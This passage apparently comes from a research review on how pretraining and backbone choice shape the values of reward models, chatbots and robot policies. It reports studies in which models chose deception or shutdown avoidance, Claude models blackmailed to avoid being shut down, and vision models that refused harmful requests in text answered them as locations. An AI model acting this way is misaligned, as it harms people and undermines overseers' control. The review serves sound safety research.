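A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave less clear results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher for both questions, which is hard to interpret as a difference in values.

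The ten reward models differ in size, developer and training method as well as backbone. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion weights, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. The survey therefore shows that the two groups differ, but it can't show on its own that the difference comes from the backbones.

### The same difference before reward training

Christian and colleagues looked for the pattern in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which had no reward training. A language model gives each possible answer a probability rather than a score, so the researchers ranked 82 nouns by probability. In the instruction-tuned versions, Llama again ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and these preferences again reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The pretrained versions, from before instruction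 tuning, showed the same pattern.

The difference therefore existed before anyone trained the models to follow instructions or predict human preferences, so the reward models' training data can't be its only source. Preference training might still remove the difference.

### How much preference data closes the gap

In their controlled training runs, the researchers saved each reward model every 1,000 steps. When they trained on the dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. The Gemma-based model gave higher scores to agency words such as "choice" as training went on, while the Llama-based model did the same for communion words such as "families".

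They then trained reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount did. Closing the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

That number doesn't apply to every pair of backbones. In an exploratory test, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not narrow during training on the smaller dataset. After about 100,000 comparisons from the other dataset, the Qwen-based model still differed from both the Llama-based and Gemma-based ones.

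The researchers also examined Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and a large gap remained between the two. However, that group had kept the backbone's text-output layer and added a loss term that preserves the model's ability to generate text. As Christian and colleagues point out, this may also have preserved the backbone's leanings, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would be too few to close the gap in ordinary reward training.

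The figure of 100,000 is uncertain for other reasons. The researchers trained one model per setting, so they don't know how much the gap would vary between random seeds. They also used only LoRA, and full fine-tuning might close the gap sooner. But they measured only agency and communion, and other values might take more data to change. General preference data probably contain few comparisons between freedom and love, so much of the correction must come indirectly from comparisons about other things.

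### Two routes into a chatbot

The mathematics of reinforcement learning from human feedback separates the effect of a chatbot's own starting weights from that of the reward model's scores. Developers usually train the chatbot, or policy, $\pi$ to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model it starts as, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. For a prompt $x$, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

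The second term is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty weaker. Now define a new distribution

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

where $Z_x$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

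$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z_x$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible policy is $\pi_r$ itself. Real training only approximates it. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, $Z_x$ cancels and leaves

$$\frac{\pi_r(a)}{\pi_r(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b)} \times e^{\beta\,(r(a)-r(b))}$$

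Pretraining can affect both factors on the right. The first contains the chatbot's starting odds, and the second contains the reward model's scores, which reflect any leaning the reward model inherited from its backbone.

Suppose that only "Love" and "Freedom" are possible answers, that the reward model scores "Freedom" higher by 1, and that $\beta = 1$. If the base model outputs "Love" with probability 0.8, the odds of "Love" are 4 to 1. Training divides these odds by $e \approx 2.72$, which gives 1.47 to 1, or a probability of about 0.60. If the base model outputs "Love" with probability 0.2, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.092, or a probability of about 0.08. After training with the same reward, the first chatbot usually outputs "Love" and the second usually outputs "Freedom".

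Now suppose a reward model built on another backbone scores "Love" higher by 1. The table gives the final probability of "Love" for each combination in this invented example.

| Base model's probability of "Love" | Reward model favours "Freedom" | Reward model favours "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The chatbot and the reward model commonly start from the same backbone. If that backbone leans towards "Love", the two effects reinforce each other and the probability rises to 0.92.

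A developer who weakens the penalty to train harder on the reward reduces the influence of the chatbot's starting weights but increases that of the reward model's leanings. At $\beta = 5$, from either starting point, the reward model that favours "Freedom" lowers the probability of "Love" below 0.03, and the other reward model raises it above 0.97.

Christian and colleagues also used the formula in reverse. For any two language models, one can ask what reward would have turned model 1 into model 2. Up to a constant for each prompt, the answer is

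$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}$$

This ratio can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever output, so the researchers multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. To check the measure, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When they compared it with the original Gemma, all ten words were at the top of the list.

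Researchers calculated what reward would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and the gap generally grew with model size. The difference therefore isn't specific to the two small models used in training.

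### From single words to conduct

People rarely ask a chatbot for a single word, so findings about one-word answers may not apply to its usual responses. The earlier token-search study found a similar pattern in high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens, although its search for longer answers couldn't guarantee finding the best ones. Still, very few real responses are that short, and a preference for the word "freedom" need not affect the advice a chatbot gives about a family dispute.

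Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, provide independent evidence from a different kind of task. They gave language models short scenes in which, for example, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks how it tasted. The model chose among eight replies, which ranged from blunt to evasive. The researchers then fitted a model of human politeness, in which the value of a reply $u$ is

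$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The three terms cover conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. The fitted weights $\omega$ estimate how the language model trades off these aims.

Researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on each of two preference datasets with each of two methods, making eight combinations. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model appeared to influence the final weights more than the choice of dataset or method. One of the methods, a standard form of reinforcement learning, used the same reward model for both Qwen and Llama, so the reward model can't explain differences between the resulting policies. However, the developers of Qwen and Llama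 had already instruction-tuned both models, which could account for some of the difference.

The evidence also covers few model families. Christian and colleagues studied two in depth and a third briefly, and Murthy and colleagues compared two. These are enough to show that the choice of backbone can matter, but too few to show how much values typically vary between backbones.

It is less clear whether inherited leanings in reward models change what chatbots do. Christian and colleagues did not train a chatbot on their reward models' scores, so the effect on a policy is a prediction from the formula. Other flaws in reward models can reach policies. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) describe policies learning unwanted behaviour from flawed rewards. They found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models, and reduced some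 simple biases with a linear correction inside the trained reward model. They did not trace the biases to pretraining, and an inherited leaning towards freedom or love may be harder to correct.

### Pretraining on text about AI behaviour

Studies that change the pretraining data and keep later training the same give more direct evidence about conduct. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. They used ordinary web text for one model and removed most text about AI for another. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

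They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions, and asked which one an AI assistant would take. One of the actions was undesirable, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the undesirable action before any chatbot training.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
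| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing text about AI. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker, since they raised the rate of misbehavior by only 6 points in one set of scenarios and not at all in the other. A model that chose at random would misbehave 50% of the time, so the model trained on ordinary text may have been partly guessing rather than showing a clear tendency to misbehave.

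All four models then received identical training on conversations and preference comparisons. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples chose the undesirable action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Learning to recognise misbehaviour may have made it easier to train the model to avoid it.

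These models are small, and they chose between described actions rather than taking them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model similar to its o4-mini. The researchers added them during midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained one version on about 340 million tokens of good examples, another on as many tokens of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

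On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, good and bad examples usually had similar effects, and both versions did at least as well as the one with neither. In agentic tests, such as writing code to pass impossible tests, the three versions' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents, whether they described good or bad behaviour, may mainly have made questions of good AI behaviour more prominent to the model.

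Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, models trained on documents about the principles kept their advantage through reinforcement learning.

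Kutasov and colleagues think the original blackmail came largely from pretraining. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations, with almost no examples of an agent using tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar agentic scenario, the model falls back on what its pretraining text, including science fiction, suggests an AI would do. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because they did not pretrain a model without science fiction about AIs.

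The difference between the two companies' results probably has several causes. OpenAI used only fictional scenarios and then rewarded correct answers, whereas Anthropic also explained the reasons for good behaviour and then used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic's later training therefore encouraged the same kind of behaviour as its documents. The two companies also used different models and tests.

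### Later data that agree or conflict with the added values

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how much depends on later data. In an invented task, a model assigns crews to trading voyages, and can either follow a charter with rules about fairness or choose the cheapest crews. The researchers trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on the same amount about dispatchers who minimise cost.

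They then fine-tuned both versions on 8,192 examples in which following the charter meant choosing the cheapest crew. On new cases where the two conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both motives fit the fine-tuning data, so the earlier training determined which one each version acted on.

The first version's adherence to the charter fell from 90% to 13% when 164 of the examples, or 2%, were replaced with cases that favoured the lowest cost. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who relied on the model's statements about its values would have missed the change in its choices.

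The charter documents also helped only a little in teaching rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. After fine-tuning on examples covering five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control trained on unrelated documents. With another model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Most of these results come from a single training run, but the effect of conflicting examples appeared across three models and several amounts of midtraining.

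Later training data can weaken a value even if they don't explicitly oppose it. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a version of Llama 3.1 8B midtrained on text about compassion and trained it further on either general helpful answers or computer code. On English questions about the treatment of animals, the models trained on code scored 32 percentage points higher than those trained on helpful answers. A natural explanation is that helpful conversations share more of the model's features with moral questions than code does, so training on them changes those features more.

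### Timing and filtering

Most of these studies added the desired values late, but it may be better to start earlier. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of their pretraining documents. Each reflection commented on its document in line with a written set of principles. They pretrained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, adding the reflections throughout for some models and only at the end for another. All the models then had the same chatbot training.

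On moral dilemmas the training data had not targeted, reflections throughout pretraining lowered the rate of risky choices by about 19 percentage points compared with late reflections. With a smaller model and less data, the difference was only about 4 points. Late reflections were enough to make the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's refusals.

Tice and colleagues found late additions nearly as good as early ones. The final rate was 13.2% when documents were spread throughout training and 15.2% when they were added at the very end. But they wrote those documents about the same scenarios they tested. A model may need more time to learn values that it has to apply to unfamiliar dilemmas. Neither study repeated its pretraining with different seeds, so chance could also explain part of the disagreement.

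Early reflections on the dilemmas helped only when Minder and colleagues trained the chatbots on example answers that expressed the same values in a similar voice, not on the datasets' original answers. Later training on chemistry questions weakened the values of all the models, but those with early reflections stayed ahead. Replaying a small amount of safety data largely restored every model's values.

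Removing harmful text is a simpler approach, but it has not worked reliably. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues compared it with the methods of *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which rewrites harmful passages to explain their risks. They also added examples of refusals to the training text. Of their 1.7-billion-weight models, the one pretrained only on safe text was the most likely to continue harmful prompts under standard text generation. The safest models were trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, then on rewritten passages and refusals as well.

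Safe data are not enough, probably because a model with no experience of harmful text can't easily recognise it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) makes the same argument. It removes unsafe examples from an artificial world of medical advice and adds reflections on safety. Tice and colleagues had more success with filtering, but they removed text about AI rather than harmful text in general.

### Why more preference data may not be enough

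Changing the pretraining data takes a lot of computation. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on high-end processors to train each of their models. Developers can instead collect more preference comparisons, which did close the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. But the right amount depends on the backbone, and a larger dataset may not help if it has the wrong content or the developer uses the wrong training method.

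Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether further training could neutralise a political leaning. They used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. For each model, they counted the answers that matched the Democratic majority, $n_D$, and the Republican majority, $n_R$, and calculated

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_D}{n_D + n_R}$$

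A score of 0.5 means neither party's answers dominate. The researchers first fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B to score from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each copy further on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, brought all eleven copies to 0.5 when the new data were roughly balanced. With balanced data, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, left them close to where they started. DPO brought extreme copies to 0.5 only when a clear majority of the answers in the data came from the other party. Some sequences that included reinforcement learning could not neutralise the most extreme copies with any data mixture.

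The formula for $\pi_r$ also explains the result for DPO, because DPO is based on the same mathematics. If half the comparisons favour each answer, the best-fitting difference in reward is zero, and the policy keeps its starting odds. In the earlier example, a model that says "Love" 80% of the time would still say it 80% of the time after any amount of balanced data. With $\beta = 1$, lowering this to 50% requires a reward difference of $\log 4$, which corresponds to 80% of comparisons favouring "Freedom". Supervised fine-tuning does not depend on the starting odds in this way, because imitating balanced answers means giving each answer half the time.

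The leanings in this experiment came from earlier fine-tuning, so leanings from pretraining might be harder or easier to remove. Supervised fine-tuning on unbalanced data exaggerated the imbalance on questions that the data covered.

Better fine-tuning examples can greatly reduce misconduct without any change to pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios like those in their tests, and its misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples with fuller ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised people facing ethical dilemmas did at least as well.

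Changing the data used before fine-tuning still seems to help. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Anthropic researchers midtrained models on 41 million tokens of documents about desired behaviour, then fine-tuned them on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples. At every amount of fine-tuning, these models misbehaved less in agentic tests than models without the midtraining.

None of these experiments built a reward model on a network whose pretraining data had been altered, so they can't show whether such changes would remove the kind of leaning that Christian and colleagues found. Researchers could test this directly by building a reward model on each of the models that Tice and colleagues released, training them all on the same comparisons, and measuring how many comparisons it takes for their scores to converge.

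## Whether a robot policy inherits its backbone's judgement of danger

If someone asks a good VLM whether a robot should push a fork into a power socket, it will usually answer that this is dangerous. A developer who builds a robot policy on that VLM might hope that the robot will hold back from doing it. This hope depends on three premises:

- The backbone recognises the hazard.
- The recognition survives training on robot actions.
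- The policy's actions depend on the recognition.

In tests so far, policies trained only on ordinary demonstrations have not held back from dangerous actions. The argument that they would must therefore have a false premise or leave something out, and there is evidence for both.

### Safe and unsafe scenes that need the same movement

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs simulated scenes that need almost the same movement but differ in danger. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. A policy that succeeds in the safe scene has the skill to complete the unsafe one, so if it recognises the danger and acts on it, its success rate should fall sharply in the unsafe scene.

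The benchmark covers 51 risky scenarios, including fire, electrical and privacy hazards. For the main experiment, the researchers chose ten pairs and fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe versions only. They then ran each policy up to 150 times on each version of each task and recorded three events:

- **Attempt:** the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object.
- **Commit:** the gripper or the object it is moving reaches a position from which completion is imminent, such as a bottle held over a hot surface.
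- **Success:** the robot completes the task, which in an unsafe scene means that it causes the harm.

A robot that drops the fork just above the socket counts as having committed but not succeeded. The table gives averages over the ten tasks at the end of training.

| Policy | Success, safe | Attempt, unsafe | Commit, unsafe | Success, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 43% | 13% | 6% |
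| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 70% | 44% | 22% |
| NORA | 28% | 69% | 50% | 23% |
| π0 | 36% | 80% | 61% | 33% |

Each policy completed the unsafe tasks between 82% and 91% as often as the safe ones. The policies also became more dangerous as they became more skilled. At an early checkpoint, none of the four succeeded in more than 2% of attempts at either putting a harmful item in a drink or pouring a flammable liquid near a heat source. By the final checkpoint, π0's success rates on these two tasks had risen to 34% and 31%, although it had trained only on safe tasks.

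The small remaining gap between safe and unsafe success may reflect the policies' unfamiliarity with the unsafe instructions rather than caution. π0 committed slightly more often when inserting an object into an outlet was dangerous (80%) than when it was safe (78%). The clearest exception was microwaving an egg, where π0's commit rate was 11%, compared with 35% in the safe version. VLA-Adapter's commit rate on the same task barely changed, so π0's drop is weak evidence that the policies recognised the hazard.

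Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with π0 on a real robot arm, using harmless stand-ins such as a soft mannequin for a baby and an unplugged power strip. With 100 trials per instruction, the robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. It handed the mannequin a safe object in 89% of trials and a dangerous one in 82%.

### Why a weak policy can look safe

OpenVLA-OFT caused harm least often in the simulation, but it also completed only 7% of the safe tasks. Someone who looked only at the unsafe scenes might mistake its lack of skill for good judgement, and the early checkpoints would look even safer to them.

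Success rates can even rank two policies in the wrong order. In the dangerous outlet task, NORA succeeded slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% versus 36%) but committed much more often (62% versus 46%). NORA was more likely to bring the object to the socket and then fail at the last step.

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, found a more extreme case. They added a sentence giving a harmful or harmless reason to the instructions for ordinary simulated kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove. OpenVLA-OFT completed the plain tasks in 19 of 20 runs but failed in all 560 runs with a reason, including the harmless ones. Adding 20 filler words to the plain instruction caused no such problem. The policy had trained on one fixed instruction per task and evidently couldn't handle a full extra sentence, so a test that used only harmful reasons would have made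 it look perfectly safe.

### Whether the backbone recognises the hazard

HazardArena provides some evidence that VLMs can recognise these hazards. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-32B the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned interaction, and asked whether the next step could cause harm. The model caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard and 93% of the dangers to people, but only about three quarters of the food and chemical hazards. It caught none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a ring.

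However, this judge was a separate model with 32 billion weights, not the backbone of any of the four policies. Chen and colleagues suggest that action training may suppress or bypass the backbone's safety knowledge. Their results fit this explanation, but would look the same if π0's backbone had never recognised the hazards. Unlike the policies, the judge was also asked directly about harm. It relied heavily on the wording, catching 92% of the hazards from text alone but only 24% from the image alone.

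To test whether recognition survives, one has to examine the same backbone before and after robot training.

### The same backbones before and after robot training

Karne and Balaji did this for two model families. One runs from the language model Llama 2 to PrismaticVLM and then to OpenVLA-OFT, and the other from Gemma to PaliGemma and then to π0.5. They wrote 51 harmful reasons for five kitchen tasks and phrased each in three ways. In one implied version, the speaker asks the robot to turn on the stove because the cat likes to sit on it and should learn not to. In a more direct version, the speaker says that the hot surface will burn the cat's paws, and in the bluntest, the speaker says they want this to happen. People recognised the harmful intent in 82% of the implied versions, so most were clear enough to understand.

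The researchers trained linear probes to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones of similar length, and tested each probe on a kitchen task left out of its training. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one. The probes were almost perfect on the language models and the VLMs. The table shows how much the score fell after robot training.

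| Wording of the harm | PrismaticVLM to OpenVLA-OFT | PaliGemma to π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| Stated as a fact | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Announced as the aim | −0.14 | −0.03 |

This is the most direct evidence that robot training weakens the representation of harm. The loss was greatest where recognising the harm takes some inference, and it resembles the general loss of web knowledge during action training.

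The probes don't establish that the original backbones judged the requests to be dangerous, though. A classifier that only counted words scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the same instructions, so the probes may have largely detected vocabulary. Vocabulary can't explain the drop by itself, because every model received the same text. But the information may have moved to other layers or been encoded nonlinearly instead of disappearing. Both robot policies had also trained specifically on the simulator's tasks, so the loss might come from that last stage and not from robot training in general. All the harm was described in words, so the experiment doesn't show how robot training affects recognition of visible hazards.

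### Harm that the policy encodes but does not act on

π0.5 completed the kitchen tasks in 97.1% of runs with a harmless reason. With a harmful reason, it completed 95.4% when the harm was implied, 96.6% when the instruction stated it as a fact and 95.4% when the speaker announced it as the aim. Each figure comes from 175 runs, so these differences are negligible.

For blunt requests, the probe score had fallen by only 0.03, so harmful and harmless requests were still easy to tell apart from π0.5's activations. Yet this difference had almost no effect on the robot's behaviour. Even if robot training fully preserved the backbone's recognition of danger, the robot might not be any safer.

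We saw earlier that policies can encode the object an instruction names and still reach for a different one. Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each input contributes to π0.5's actions, using the attention weights and the vectors they multiply. On a real robot, the instruction accounted for 9.7% of the measured contribution. If a policy uses the instruction so little when choosing an object, information about the speaker's intent probably has little influence too. The measure is approximate, because a small contribution can still decide between two actions.

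For visible hazards, the evidence is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (2026) showed three VLAs frames from about 1,500 videos of household robots causing harm, such as starting a kitchen fire. As the harm became visible, activity in the vision and language layers changed unusually fast, while the layers that generate actions responded less. The first predicted movement was usually towards the danger.

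However, things also move and change appearance when a robot drops a mug or starts a fire. Controlling for this reduced the response in the vision and language layers to about a third. Vo and Phung note that an unusual activation doesn't establish that a model recognised danger. They didn't compare the policies' movements with those for calm scenes, and the instruction was always to complete the household task, so the policies might have moved the same way if nothing had gone wrong.

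### No demonstrations of holding still

The hopeful argument also depends on a policy being able to refrain from acting, but policies learn to imitate demonstrators who almost always carry out the task. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that standard robot datasets have no examples where the correct response is to stay still. Some developers even delete the robot's pauses.

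Six policies received an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six started moving in every one of 200 episodes, and five completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Telling the policies not to move if they had no task didn't stop any of them. Two versions of GR00T N1.7 also completed a task in 61% to 73% of episodes when the instruction described something impossible.

The researchers then replaced 15% of the instructions in the fine-tuning data with empty, neutral or random text, made staying still the correct response to it, and fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on the result. The policies no longer completed tasks when given such text, although only one of three training runs produced a policy that reliably kept the arm in place. The policies still started moving when the instruction described an impossible task. They seem to have learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a task,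 which is much easier than judging whether a task should be done.

These instructions were meaningless or impossible rather than dangerous. Still, a policy that moves regardless of the instruction has no obvious way to act cautiously, even if its backbone recognises a hazard.

### One model answering in text or with a location

A model can behave less safely when the form of its answer changes, even if its weights stay the same. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave five VLMs each image and harmful question twice, once for an answer in text and once for an answer marked with a point or a box. In one example, the model had to choose an object to place on a conveyor belt so that it would roll off and injure someone. A model that refused to answer in text returned a box around an object for the same question.

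| Type of request | Matched pairs | Refusal in text | Refusal with a point or box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 659 | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Social stereotypes | 14,578 | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Physical safety around robots | 164 | 43.8% | 12.7% |

Averaged over the five models, refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower when the answer was a location. The gap appeared for every model and every type of request. Models marking the wrong object can't explain it, because the researchers counted a box around a clearly irrelevant object as a refusal. But about 95% of the 15,401 pairs concern stereotypes, and there are only 164 of the requests most relevant to robots.

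VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the stereotype questions, its reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, but it marked a person in more than 99% of its answers. This mismatch was much less common for the other types of request, where the reasoning seldom supported refusal.

Shayegani and colleagues think the gap arises because models learn to refuse in text but learn to point from examples that never include a refusal. The output format could also contribute, since a list of coordinates leaves no room for a refusal. But when the researchers told models they could refuse by returning dummy coordinates, a gap remained for every model tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 39.6% to 73.2% on the physical-safety requests, while VisionReasoner stayed below 5% on all three types of request.

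These models output points in an image rather than motor commands, so none of them is a robot policy. But some robots move towards locations that a VLM selects. The results also show that a refusal learned in one form may not carry over to another, even before a model is trained on robot actions.

### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner on 120 to 300 refusals, mostly to requests for a location, along with ordinary pointing tasks and harmless requests that the models should answer. When asked to answer with a point or box, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate rose from 9.7% to 96.5% on direct-harm requests and from 4.9% to 68.9% on physical-safety requests, even though the fine-tuning data included no physical-safety requests. Its accuracy at ordinary pointing did not change, but refusals rose from 15.3% to 24.7% on a separate benchmark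 of harmless requests that look risky.

The form of the safety examples mattered. When the researchers removed all those that asked for a location, refusal with a point or box fell to between 0% and 3.0%, below the original model's rate. The remaining training data had only 20 refusals and about 1,500 ordinary pointing examples, which may have strengthened the habit of answering. Yet the 20 refusals were enough to raise refusal in text on two of the three types of request. Removing the text examples instead left refusal high in both forms.

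Shayegani and colleagues also looked for the change in the models' activations. They averaged the activations for harmful text prompts, $\mu_1$, and for harmless ones, $\mu_0$. The difference between these averages is a refusal direction, a line along which earlier work had found that language models represent whether to refuse. The position of a new request with activation $h$ along this line is

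$$p(h) = \frac{(h-\mu_0)\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\lVert \mu_1-\mu_0 \rVert^2}$$

so that a typical harmless prompt scores 0 and a typical harmful one scores 1. In the original VisionReasoner, harmful requests for a location averaged only 0.08, close to the 0.04 for benign ones. The matching text questions lay further towards the harmful end. After fine-tuning, harmful requests for a location rose to 0.49, while benign ones rose only to 0.11. Qwen3-VL-8B changed in a similar way, from 0.23 to 0.56 for harmful requests and from 0.15 to 0.25 for benign ones.

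This suggests that asking for a location already makes the original models' internal response to a harmful request look more like their response to a harmless one. The models don't seem to recognise the request as something to refuse and then fail only because they must answer in coordinates. The researchers didn't alter activations along this direction to see whether refusals changed, so the evidence is correlational. A model might also represent the harm elsewhere, since a direction linked to refusal need not capture everything the model encodes about danger.

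### Refusals taught as movements

Chen and colleagues tried a similar approach with robots. They generated demonstrations in which the robot receives an unsafe instruction, approaches the objects and returns to its starting position without carrying out the instruction. They mixed these with an equal number of safe demonstrations.

| Policy | Training | Success, safe | Commit, unsafe | Success, unsafe |
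|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Safe demonstrations only | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| VLA-Adapter | With refusals | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| π0 | Safe demonstrations only | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| π0 | With refusals | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The fall in π0's commit rate is the best evidence that the policy stopped because of the instruction and did not just become clumsier. On the real robot, unsafe success fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, and success on safe tasks did not fall.

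But π0 may have learned to recognise particular words and objects instead of danger in general. In simulation, refusal training mostly stopped it from carrying out dangerous tasks that look or sound different from their safe versions, such as inserting something into an outlet. The remaining failures were mostly in pairs that are hard to tell apart, such as handing a baby a safe or a dangerous object. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy relies on surface features. But on the real robot, it completely stopped handing over dangerous objects, so the difficulty may depend on the particular objects and instructions.

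The refusal demonstrations came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so these results don't show inheritance either. A direct test would be to leave some hazards out of the refusal demonstrations and check whether the policy still refuses tasks that involve them. A matched control could use a backbone whose pretraining data contained nothing about those hazards. If both policies refused equally often, the backbone's knowledge of the hazards would have made no difference.

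A policy that refuses a task at the start may still fail to stop once the task is under way. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task, then handing control to a policy trained to avoid it. A policy trained to return to its starting position, as in HazardArena, still completed the task in 11.6% of episodes and caused an accident, such as dropping an object, in 4.1%. Some other methods kept the robot from turning on a stove when used from the start of the task but almost never stopped it after a handover.

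Liu and colleagues instead relabelled every moment of the forbidden demonstrations with a command to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it was. This lowered completion to 1.3%, with no recorded accidents. The robot learned to stop tasks that the developers had chosen in advance, and staying still suits only some of them. For instance, a robot holding a pan over a fire should move it away.

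### Authority and context that weights cannot hold

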